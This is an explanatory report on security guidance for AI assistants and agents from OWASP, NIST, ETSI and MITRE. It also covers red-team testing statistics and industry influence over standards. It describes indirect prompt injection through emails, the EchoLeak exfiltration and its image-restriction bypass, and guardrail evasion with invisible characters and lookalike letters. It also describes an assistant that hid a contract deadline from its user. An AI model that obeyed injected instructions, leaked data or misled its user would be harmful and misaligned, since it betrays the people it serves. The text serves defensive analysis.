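OWASP's volunteers published the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. Testers who follow this voluntary guide examine the model, the application built around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use. Indirect prompt injection belongs mainly to the application stage, where testers try to get past guardrails and plant malicious material in the data that the application retrieves. They would therefore send the mailbox assistant a malicious email as well as type attacks into the chat window.

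Over 170 authors have contributed to another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, which has more than 300 pages on threats and controls. Its *AI Security Overview* describes the LLM Top 10 as intentionally incomplete and meant for quick awareness. It suggests that anyone connecting a model to other software ask what the model can "read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges". The question is useful because an engineer can answer it from the product's design before anyone has found a working attack.

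The answer also depends on who controls each part. A company that rents a model from a supplier can't retrain it, but it chooses the tools and permissions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, argues in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that guidance should address each actor separately and cover only the layers that actor controls. Google's labels for who can implement a control are a simple version of this.

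### From the 2023 guidelines to NIST's overlays

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, America's CISA and agencies from other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The non-binding guidelines advised developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, although few companies used agents at the time.

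NIST is working on something more specific. It already maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems of all kinds, which US federal agencies have to use. An overlay adapts those controls to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls with supplementary guidance. For instance, SP 800-53 has a control called "least privilege", which limits users and programs to the access they need for their tasks. An overlay for agents might add that the limit has to depend on the current task, so that an assistant summarising new mail can't also search old invoices. (This example is not NIST's.)

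The overlays will draw on AI 100-2, so its classes of attack should influence which controls NIST selects. But an engineer can't yet look up the control for indirect prompt injection. NIST aimed to publish a first draft in late 2025, but in January 2026 it released an outline for predictive AI, such as spam filters. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) scheduled the first full drafts for release by June 2026, placed the agent overlay last of five volumes, and set 2027 as the completion date for the series. In October 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the outline. The main change was the new name, adopted because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

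Companies can help draft the overlays through an open Slack channel, and NIST says that organisations are not required to use them. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) explains how to apply its general security framework to AI. Seven of the draft's nine authors work for MITRE, which owns the ATLAS catalogue. One of the seven, Marissa Dotter, also co-wrote the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's account of how ATLAS has grown.

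### What companies told NIST about agents

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which asked the public how to secure agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. Commenters thought the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting, and asked the government for advice on putting them into practice.

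Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a think tank's digest of the filings, describes indirect prompt injection as the consensus top threat. It reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued that defences inside the model are not enough. They wanted at least one *deterministic* layer, meaning ordinary software that applies a fixed rule whatever the model has read. Commenters also preferred adding to NIST's existing frameworks over creating a separate one.

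Security firms have an interest in telling the government that models need outside protection. Perplexity's filing is more persuasive on this point because the company runs agents for millions of users and is admitting a limit of its own products. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly edited version of that filing, describes several layers of defence, ending with a fixed policy that the model can't override.

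### ETSI's standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. A company that claims to follow the standard must meet the provisions that use "shall", while those that use "should" are recommendations.

ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software, but none of the requirements mentions it, so engineers have to work from more general ones. ETSI requires companies to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and to give a system only the permissions it needs. It also requires them to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs when designing the model, but it is unclear whether this covers an email that arrives years later.

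Withstanding prompt injection is hard to define. Participants in Gray Swan's competitions broke every model, so a strict assessor would fail every assistant that reads outside text. ETSI concedes that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place. A separate ETSI document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. Assessors will probably need to agree on how much failure to tolerate.

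Two other requirements address problems with disclosure. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the businesses that run the system, and those businesses must tell users. The lack of a patch would therefore not excuse a vendor from disclosing prompt injection. Companies must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, a requirement that more than a third of the AI vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample would have failed. For red teaming, ETSI recommends but does not require that developers share their test results with the businesses that run the system, and that both use independent testers.

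The standard developed from the 2023 guidelines and a British code of practice, on which the UK government consulted widely in 2024, according to Wired-Gov. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's list for agents, says he wrote the code's implementation guide and that the guide is now part of ETSI's work. ETSI also refers readers to SAIF, ATLAS's mitigations, OWASP's AI Exchange and documents from Cisco, Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but only for information, so a company can conform without following any of them. ETSI cites the older edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition was already nine months old.

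National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but companies don't have to follow it unless a customer contract requires it. The Estonian version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A separate draft standard, prEN 18282, may have more legal weight because it is meant to support the EU's AI Act. OWASP's AI Exchange says it has contributed 70 pages to that draft.

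### Reusing the attacks

Red teams' methods spread through testing tools as well as written guidance. NVIDIA's garak labels its probes with catalogue entries, such as "owasp:llm01" for prompt injection, so users can sort scan results by OWASP category. Fujitsu says in an OWASP press release (2026) that it also uses the project's mappings to develop its own commercial scanners for agents and language models.

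Labels also make it easy to produce a coverage matrix, a table that shows which of a catalogue's categories a test or product addresses. The security vendor Lakera publishes one called *Security Framework Coverage*. For each item in OWASP's lists and ATLAS, Lakera separates what its guardrails do while an agent is running, what its risk assessments do beforehand, and what depends on the customer's own design. The last column is useful because customers can see from it that buying the product won't be enough. But the matrix doesn't show how often the guardrails work.

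Suppose a red team tests the mailbox assistant against three OWASP categories and gets these invented results.

| OWASP category | What the team tried | Tries | Successes | Entry in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions typed by the user | 300 | 0 | Tested |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in an email | 50 | 6 | Tested |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation | 0 | – | Tested |
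| Sensitive information disclosure | Requests for another user's mail | 20 | 0 | Tested |
| Excessive agency | Requests to delete mail without approval | 0 | – | Not tested |

The team has tested two of the three categories, so it could report 67% coverage. Asking the assistant once to delete a message would raise coverage to 100% without making the assistant any safer.

Prompt injection counts as tested even though instructions hidden in emails worked 12% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 such emails has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that combined all 350 attempts would give a success rate of 1.7%, because none of the 300 typed attacks worked. The calendar invitation also falls within a tested category, although nobody has tried it.

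Even a row with no successes can mean very little. If all 20 requests for another user's mail fail, the true success rate could still be around 14%, because at that rate all 20 would fail in about one of every 20 such tests. With 300 failed tries, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 1%, but only for the kinds of attack that the team used.

A better matrix would give the version tested and the number of attempts and successes for each route into the product. It would also split "success" into two outcomes, whether the model followed the instruction and whether any data left the company, since the first can happen without the second.

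The same weakness affects questionnaires. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* includes a question on whether a company has tested how its agent handles prompt injection. A company can truthfully answer yes even if its agent failed every test.

Threat emulation, in which defenders repeat an attacker's known steps on their own system, gives more informative results because it shows whether the attack works. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense wrote its first scenarios as playbooks for Ansible, a tool that runs a list of steps automatically. A company can run the same playbook before and after a repair to learn whether the repair stops that attack, but a real attacker would change the email used in it.

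### Do the recommended defences work?

Filters are the easiest defence to test, and the results are discouraging. Srivastava and colleagues describe one study in which attackers got past widely used guardrails by adding invisible characters, swapping letters for lookalikes, or computing small changes to the text. The highest evasion rate, for the most successful combination of attack and target, was 100%. In another study they review, guardrail performance varied drastically with the style of attack, and simple detectors sometimes did as well as the most advanced ones on unfamiliar examples.

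Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested this more thoroughly in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had mostly tested against fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. They got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time.

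The inventors' low rates and these high ones can both be correct, because an attacker can keep rewriting a blocked email, while a fixed set of attacks doesn't change after a failure.

Filters can still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues had time, skill and many tries, and mostly attacked research prototypes. A criminal who sends the same email to thousands of companies may never adapt it, and a filter can stop such an attacker cheaply. The choice of model also matters, because attacks in the later Gray Swan competition succeeded far less often against the best models than against the worst. Li and colleagues ask for adaptive security benchmarks, which would at least make it harder for vendors to inflate their claims.

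Stricter filtering also blocks more legitimate email. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, ten of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each day, the filter stops nine attacks, misses one, and blocks about 1,000 legitimate emails. The company could make the filter stricter to catch the remaining attack, but employees would lose even more real mail and would probably ask someone to turn the filter off.

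None of these studies measures whether companies that follow SAIF or ETSI's standard suffer fewer attacks. That would require comparing similar companies that do and don't follow the guidance, and knowing about attacks the victims may have missed. So far the evidence covers individual defences, mostly filters and model training, because researchers can test these on a laboratory copy of a model.

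### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Determined attackers get past filters, so newer guidance tells developers to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. OpenAI advises companies to prevent untrusted content from "independently authorizing consequential actions", and to use controls that still work when an agent is mistaken. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn against relying on written instructions to the model. They want ordinary software to check which data a user may see before any of it reaches the model. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed rules with defences that use a model's reasoning.

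Rittenhouse and Johnson's check would stop an employee from talking an assistant into revealing a colleague's salary. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot leaked data that the victim was allowed to read. To prevent that kind of attack, developers have to break the combination that Willison describes: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out.

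Each way of breaking it makes the assistant less useful. If the mailbox assistant can't read private mail, it has little use. If it ignores mail from strangers, it will miss messages from new customers. Stopping it from sending data to unknown addresses is usually the least disruptive choice, since few users need an assistant to load images from servers they have never heard of. Developers can also apply this limit only when the risk is present, for instance by blocking outgoing messages once the assistant has read something from outside the company.

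A fixed rule has an advantage over a filter because an attacker can't get around it by rewording the email. But a rule can still have gaps. Copilot already restricted where images could come from, and Aim bypassed this restriction through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch a page from the attacker's server. Microsoft could permanently close a gap like that, but it can't yet permanently prevent prompt injection itself.

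Limits on actions also don't prevent harm an assistant can cause within its permissions. In the Gray Swan scenario where the assistant hid a contract deadline from its user, it sent nothing and used only the access its job required. A developer could forbid it from marking messages as read, but the summary would still be wrong.

Permissions are harder to judge when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads outside mail but can't send anything, and another can send messages but never reads outside mail. Each looks safe on its own. But if the first passes its notes to the second, a stranger's emailed instruction can reach the second agent and lead it to send the invoice outside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, warned in its response to NIST on agents that a framework which certifies components separately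 could approve a system whose agents cause harm together. A red team would have to attack the two agents as one system to find the leak.

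## Industry influence over shared security standards

Many of the people who write security guidance for AI work for companies with a stake in the result. Some of these companies make the products that customers judge by the guidance, while others sell the filters and tests it recommends. The catalogues would contain far less without their contributions. But a company could use its position to keep out an embarrassing entry, soften one, or promote a risk that its own product addresses.

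Companies that make AI assistants and companies that sell security filters don't always want the same guidance. The mailbox assistant's maker would probably like the guidance to include setting permissions carefully, since a customer who didn't would share the blame for a leak. A company that sells filters would rather see filters treated as essential. The two might limit each other's influence on that question. But both would lose business if customers kept assistants away from private mail altogether, so neither has much reason to recommend that.

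### What would count as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for regulatory capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must be the cause. Persuading a regulator to adopt a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is benefiting from a bad rule that industry did not influence. For a vulnerability catalogue, the test would be whether an entry serves its readers badly because of a company's influence. Meeting attendance lists show who had the opportunity to influence an entry, but they can't establish that either condition was met.

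Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about US policy on general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and selective release of information in 9. Their framework also includes "private regulator capture", meaning influence over private bodies such as auditors and standards organisations. Companies usually have more money and staff for standards work than other participants, and they can delay a committee's work as well as persuade its members.

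Wei and colleagues did not examine CVE, ATLAS or the OWASP lists, so their study doesn't show that any of this has happened to a security catalogue. They counted how many experts raised each mechanism, not how often it succeeds. The experts came from academia, government and civil society, so the companies had no chance to respond. Some mechanisms may matter less here, since a company can ignore OWASP's list and has less need to lobby against it. Selective release of information probably matters more, because vendors decide which bug reports to accept and when to disclose a flaw.

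People also draw opposite conclusions from the danger of regulatory capture. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls AI companies' control over regulation a threat to the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns against hasty legislation, because lawmakers who don't understand a technology turn to the dominant companies for advice, and those companies are "not disinterested". Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests.

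### Who has a seat

Several security projects name enough of the people involved for outsiders to count them. OWASP credits 83 people on the contributor page of its AI Exchange. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense is behind ATLAS's recent growth, and its *2025 Impact Report* names the 14 members of the Advisory Council that guides the center's strategy. For comparison, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counts members of JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. The observatory is a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying.

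| Group | People | Companies and consultancies | Universities and research institutes | Government | Civil society | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review board for OWASP's agentic list | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Authors of NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OWASP AI Exchange contributors | 83 | 42 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| Advisory Council of MITRE's center | 14 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
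| JTC 21 members identified by the observatory | 143 | 78 | 23 | Not given | 13 | 29 |

The AI Exchange figures are rough. Thirty-three contributors list no employer, so companies' share of contributors could be from about half to nine-tenths. A few of the 42 are also doubtful, such as one whose employer appears only as "Stealth". The page is also incomplete, since OWASP elsewhere counts more than 170 authors.

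Contributors who work for companies also have very different interests. The AI Exchange's contributors include staff of Capital One, BNP Paribas and UBS, and the Advisory Council has members from four banks and a hospital company. Banks and hospitals buy AI products and suffer when those products fail, so they have good reason to want honest entries. Only one AI Exchange contributor names OpenAI as an employer, and none names Anthropic or Google. OWASP's review board is less balanced, because at least six of its seven company members work for firms that sell AI or AI security.

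None of the four security groups includes anyone who clearly represents consumers or workers. Their absence may matter little when a group writes an entry on forged messages between agents, which takes engineering expertise. It matters more when a group decides how much risk is acceptable, because the people whose email might leak have no say in that decision.

A reviewer may request the same change out of expertise or self-interest, and counting reviewers doesn't show which. Knowing who else supported the change can help. If a bank's engineer and a university researcher both agree with a vendor, the vendor is probably giving sound technical advice. If only vendors want a change and it reduces their duties, readers have reason to be suspicious. To judge this, readers would need to see who requested each change and how the editors responded.

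### The European comparison

JTC 21's standards will have more force than any security catalogue. Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. A biased definition could therefore weaken legal protection across the EU.

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned it. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. The observatory couldn't confirm every person's membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts took part.

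In February 2026, the European Commission gave the EU's ombudsman a very different account. It cited a questionnaire, begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics.

Both counts could be roughly right, depending on how the consultants are classified. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, corporations would make up only 38% of it. Nobody outside the committee can tell whether they did. It would matter because the observatory's sources say that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office, and consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

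Committee membership also doesn't fully show who has influence. One expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on a national committee estimated that about 20 people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, which can vote, while the EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses can't vote.

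The Commission replies that translating law into technical requirements takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the standards' main users. Smaller interests also hold some important posts. The small-business group leads the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' group leads a task force on inclusiveness.

Secrecy makes these claims hard to check. The code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that access to membership details, agendas and minutes remained an important issue. OWASP is more open in this respect, since readers can look up who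 reviewed its agentic list and where they work.

### What sponsors get for their money

OWASP launched a sponsorship programme for its generative AI project, which publishes both Top 10 lists (OWASP, 2024). The 11 initial sponsors included the security companies HiddenLayer, Lakera, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk. Nine more joined in April 2025 (OWASP, 2025), and others followed in 2026. OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* gives the annual prices.

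| Size of sponsor | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Startup with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, a sponsor gets its logo on the website and in each document the project produces, as well as joint webinars, event discounts and access to media partners. OWASP promises that sponsorship "does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased". If a larger company buys a sponsor, the price goes up to match the new size. A startup with Gold sponsorship would owe another $12,500 if a company with more than 1,000 employees bought it.

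These sponsorship fees are small for a large security company, but they may matter to a volunteer project that describes the OWASP Foundation's support as limited. Even if all 11 original sponsors had paid today's highest rate, the total would have been $385,000 a year. A project that relies on security vendors might hesitate to publish a finding that those vendors' main product doesn't work, even if no sponsor asks it to hold back.

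Staff time may be worth more than sponsorship fees. Lasso Security and PromptArmor said at the launch that they contributed to the project as well as sponsoring it, and PromptArmor's contribution included its own research on AI threats. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, according to OWASP. Anyone can contribute to the project for free, but a company can pay an employee to spend weeks on this work, while an unpaid volunteer usually can't spare that much time.

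OWASP's AI Exchange has separate sponsors and makes them a bolder offer. Their listed benefits include taking part in "the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". This may be little more than sales language, because people can contribute to the Exchange without paying. Still, the project does work on standards. Its contributor page credits 17 people with reviewing an AI Act standard in summer 2026. Ten of them name a company as their employer, including OpenAI and the security vendor Straiker, which is presumably the gold sponsor listed as "Straker".

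Members of the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense fund its research, propose ideas and help choose the projects its staff work on. The center advertises this influence, telling prospective members that they will be "at the helm" of the programme. The top tier, Research Partners, also advises on strategy. Non-profits can join only by invitation. Secure AI, the project that expanded ATLAS, was the center's largest and had 17 members, including all ten Research Partners. The Coalition for Secure AI also has paying sponsors, but contributors don't have to be sponsors.

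Members can benefit commercially from this research. One told the center that working on joint projects had helped it build an insider-threat product faster than it could have alone. The center makes the results public, so competitors can use them too.

The choice of projects affects which subjects a catalogue covers, even if every entry is accurate. If the members are mostly banks and security vendors, the center may study attacks on financial chatbots long before attacks on software used by schools. Outsiders would need a list of the proposals the center rejected, and who made them, to judge whether money has distorted the work. They could compare OWASP's acceptance rates for proposals from sponsors and from other contributors, although a higher rate for sponsors might only mean sponsors had more time to prepare.

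### Which harms count as security

A company can also influence a catalogue by deciding what its red team looks for, before anyone drafts an entry. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that companies define red teaming differently, according to their priorities and "brand".

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews to study how testers make and judge sets of attack prompts. It found that testers had no fixed definition of harm and decided what counted as harmful as they chose tasks, wrote prompts and evaluated answers. The paper recommends testing whole interactions instead of isolated questions and answers. For example, each reply the mailbox assistant drafts might be harmless, but an employee who sends hundreds without reading them could lose track of what the company has promised its customers.

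Timing and regulation can further narrow what red teams look for. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), red teams often arrive when development is almost finished, which puts unspoken limits on what they can challenge. Organisations with regulatory duties often do only enough to meet the minimum set by outside authorities, for instance by testing against lists of sensitive keywords. If companies help to write that minimum and then test only for what it requires, they will produce little evidence that it is too low.

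*Brainrot* (2026) argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked AI risks, and attributes current priorities partly to company-led initiatives. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. One said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than their critics. A debate about a filter's success rate, for example, may leave no time to discuss whether the product should read private mail at all.

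But companies are not solely responsible for the narrow scope of the security catalogues. Security specialists focused on confidentiality, integrity and availability long before commercial chatbots existed, and a catalogue that included every social harm would be hard to maintain. Some companies' own taxonomies are broader than the public ones. Microsoft's covers organisational knowledge loss, which is close to deskilling, and Cisco's includes hate speech. Among the public catalogues, OWASP's LLM list has an entry for misinformation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* argues that many red teams worry too much about existential risks and too little about present harms, which suggests that companies look for more than ordinary software flaws.

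It would be more suspicious if a company changed its definition of security to suit its interests, because a legitimate technical boundary should stay the same when money is at stake. For example, a vendor might refuse to pay researchers for reports of toxic output because "this isn't a security problem", then sell a filter for toxic output as a security product.

### From a risk list to a sales pitch

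Companies also use the finished lists to sell products. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises OWASP's ten risks for agents and matches them to features of Copilot Studio, which is for building agents, and Agent 365, which is for supervising them. The article also names the two members of Microsoft's AI Red Team who served on OWASP's review board. The table shows some of the matches and the questions they leave open.

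| OWASP risk | Microsoft's answer | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Agent 365 can detect prompt injection | How often does it miss one? |
| Memory and context poisoning | No feature named | How would a customer find a planted instruction? |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Customers can disable or restrict an agent | How does an agent recognise a forged message? |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Controls prevent data leaks and detect risky interactions | What stops a person from approving a harmful action? |
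| Rogue agents | An agent can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it | What harm can it do with the tools it already has? |

Some of these answers are useful. In Microsoft's example, an attacker persuades a support agent to add an action that forwards logs to an outside address, but the agent can't add it because its tools can only be changed by republishing. That restriction wouldn't protect a mailbox assistant that already has permission to send email. Others barely address the risk. Switching off an agent may limit the damage from a forged message, but it doesn't help the next agent recognise one.

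Microsoft gives no test results for any of the features. The article names a feature for every one of the ten risks except memory poisoning, even though Microsoft's own testers report finding it often. A separate sheet is meant to list a match for every risk, so it may cover memory poisoning. A customer who reads only the article could easily conclude that the products cover all ten risks.

This is a commercial use of the list, but it doesn't show that Microsoft shaped the list to suit its products. If Microsoft had, the article would probably contain a good answer to every risk. Competitors can publish similar tables, and customers save time when a vendor explains which features are relevant. Stronger evidence of undue influence would be a change to the draft, made after the board's review, that matched a feature Microsoft was about to release. Outsiders could check for this if OWASP published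 the reviewers' comments alongside the public draft.

OWASP also helps customers find vendors. Its AI Security Solutions Directory has separate views for generative AI security, agentic security and red teaming, and OWASP publishes criteria for choosing a red teaming company. A security manager could learn about a risk from OWASP's list, find sellers in its directory, and compare them using its criteria. Some of those sellers may have helped to write the list or paid to have their logos on it.

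For a buyer new to AI security, this is still better than relying on advertisements. A question such as "Do you test attacks hidden in documents?" would help anyone who needs an email assistant tested, whichever vendor benefits. The directory would be more worrying if sponsors were listed more easily or prominently than their competitors, or if the criteria rewarded a feature that only a few sponsors sell. Researchers could check both by comparing the directory with the sponsor list and asking independent testers to review the criteria.

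OWASP also presents the sale of its sponsors as a success. In March 2026 it listed five "sponsor alumni" bought by larger security companies, three of them among the original 11:

| Sponsor | Buyer | Original sponsor? |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Check Point | Yes |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Yes |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Yes |
| Calypso AI | F5 | No |
| SPLX | Zscaler | No |

OWASP says these purchases underscore the "foundational role" of its frameworks in shaping the market, but they are weak evidence for that. Large companies were buying AI security firms anyway. Cisco, for example, bought Robust Intelligence, which was not among the first 11 sponsors. OWASP would need to show that sponsors were more likely to be bought than similar firms that didn't sponsor it. Even then, the reason might be that successful firms are more able to afford sponsorship.

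The claim does show how OWASP describes its value to the industry. A project that advertises its sponsors' commercial success has a reason to keep the market growing. Each new risk category gives vendors something else to sell, so the project plausibly has an incentive to add entries, although the list is limited to ten.

### Has a company's interest changed an entry?

The closest documented case concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited it and edits the corresponding item in JTC 21. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt the standard for quality management under the AI Act. The dispute delayed that work by more than a year.

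The ISO standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company whose recruitment software unfairly rejects some applicants might weigh the harm to them against its own opportunity for profit. The European Commission concluded that the two definitions were fundamentally different and ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's quality management requirement.

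The Commission's decision confirms that the standard was a poor fit, but it doesn't show that Microsoft caused the mismatch. ISO standards are expected to use ISO's general definition of risk, and the committee wrote this standard before the AI Act became law. A company might also prefer an international standard to avoid following two sets of rules. But if the push had succeeded, the public would have had weaker protection, and preventing this required a public authority with the power to refuse.

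Neither Wei and colleagues nor Corporate Europe Observatory looked for cases in which a company's interest changed an entry in a security catalogue, and neither documents one. Such cases would be hard to find, because reviewers' objections may not be public and findings that a company never submits leave no public trace. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a broad label that keeps the flaw out of counts of prompt injection. But it also rated EchoLeak as more severe than NIST did, so the record as a whole doesn't look like an attempt to play down the flaw.

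Some shared standards include material that is awkward for the companies that contributed to them. OWASP's agentic list names six real cases, and at least three involve products of companies with staff on its review board. EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, another case involved Amazon Q, and a third involved GitHub, which Microsoft owns. NIST's taxonomy, which has two authors from Cisco, warns about the kind of detector that Cisco recommends.

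These examples are some evidence that companies can't remove whatever they dislike, but they are a fairly easy test because the product failures were already public and leaving them out would have looked odd. The evidence would be stronger if a company had contributed a damaging finding that nobody else knew about, especially one it couldn't fix.

### How well the safeguards work

Neutral hosts are the most basic safeguard. Neither MITRE nor OWASP sells an AI assistant, and a vendor can't publish its own rewrite of ATLAS or a Top 10 list as the official version. But both hosts rely on companies for evidence and some of their funding, so they have an interest in keeping those companies involved.

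OWASP also publishes its agentic list under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, as long as they give credit and share the new version on the same terms. A critic who thought sponsors had distorted the list could publish a corrected version, but would have difficulty getting anyone to use it. Auditors and large customers ask about OWASP's list because other people do, and they wouldn't necessarily switch to a better one.

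Public drafts let outsiders object before the final version is published, but they work best for people who are paid to read them. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many companies had commented on an earlier NIST framework for AI risk. The researchers consider this a possible, limited example of swamping officials with information. OWASP received thousands of comments on its agentic list, so the volunteers who sorted them had a lot of influence over which ones affected the list.

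Contributors to the AI Exchange follow stricter rules. They should not promote commercial tools or companies, and OWASP asks them to disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite. These rules would apply to an engineer who adds a link to their employer's scanner, but probably not to one who, without naming a product, writes that every company needs a scanner.

Incident data can correct contributors' opinions, and OWASP now gives it a quarter of the weight in its LLM ranking. The data isn't fully independent of industry, though, because vendors write many vulnerability records about their own products. OWASP also says sponsorship can support its data gathering. A sponsor would find it harder to influence thousands of public records than one draft, but the project could make any influence easier to detect by publishing the records it used and the label it gave each one.

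Wei and colleagues recommend funding standards bodies and auditors with money from outside industry. The EU similarly funds the four groups that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards, but they still struggle with the cost and length of the process. A much smaller grant could pay an engineer to review OWASP's drafts on behalf of people whose mail an AI assistant reads.
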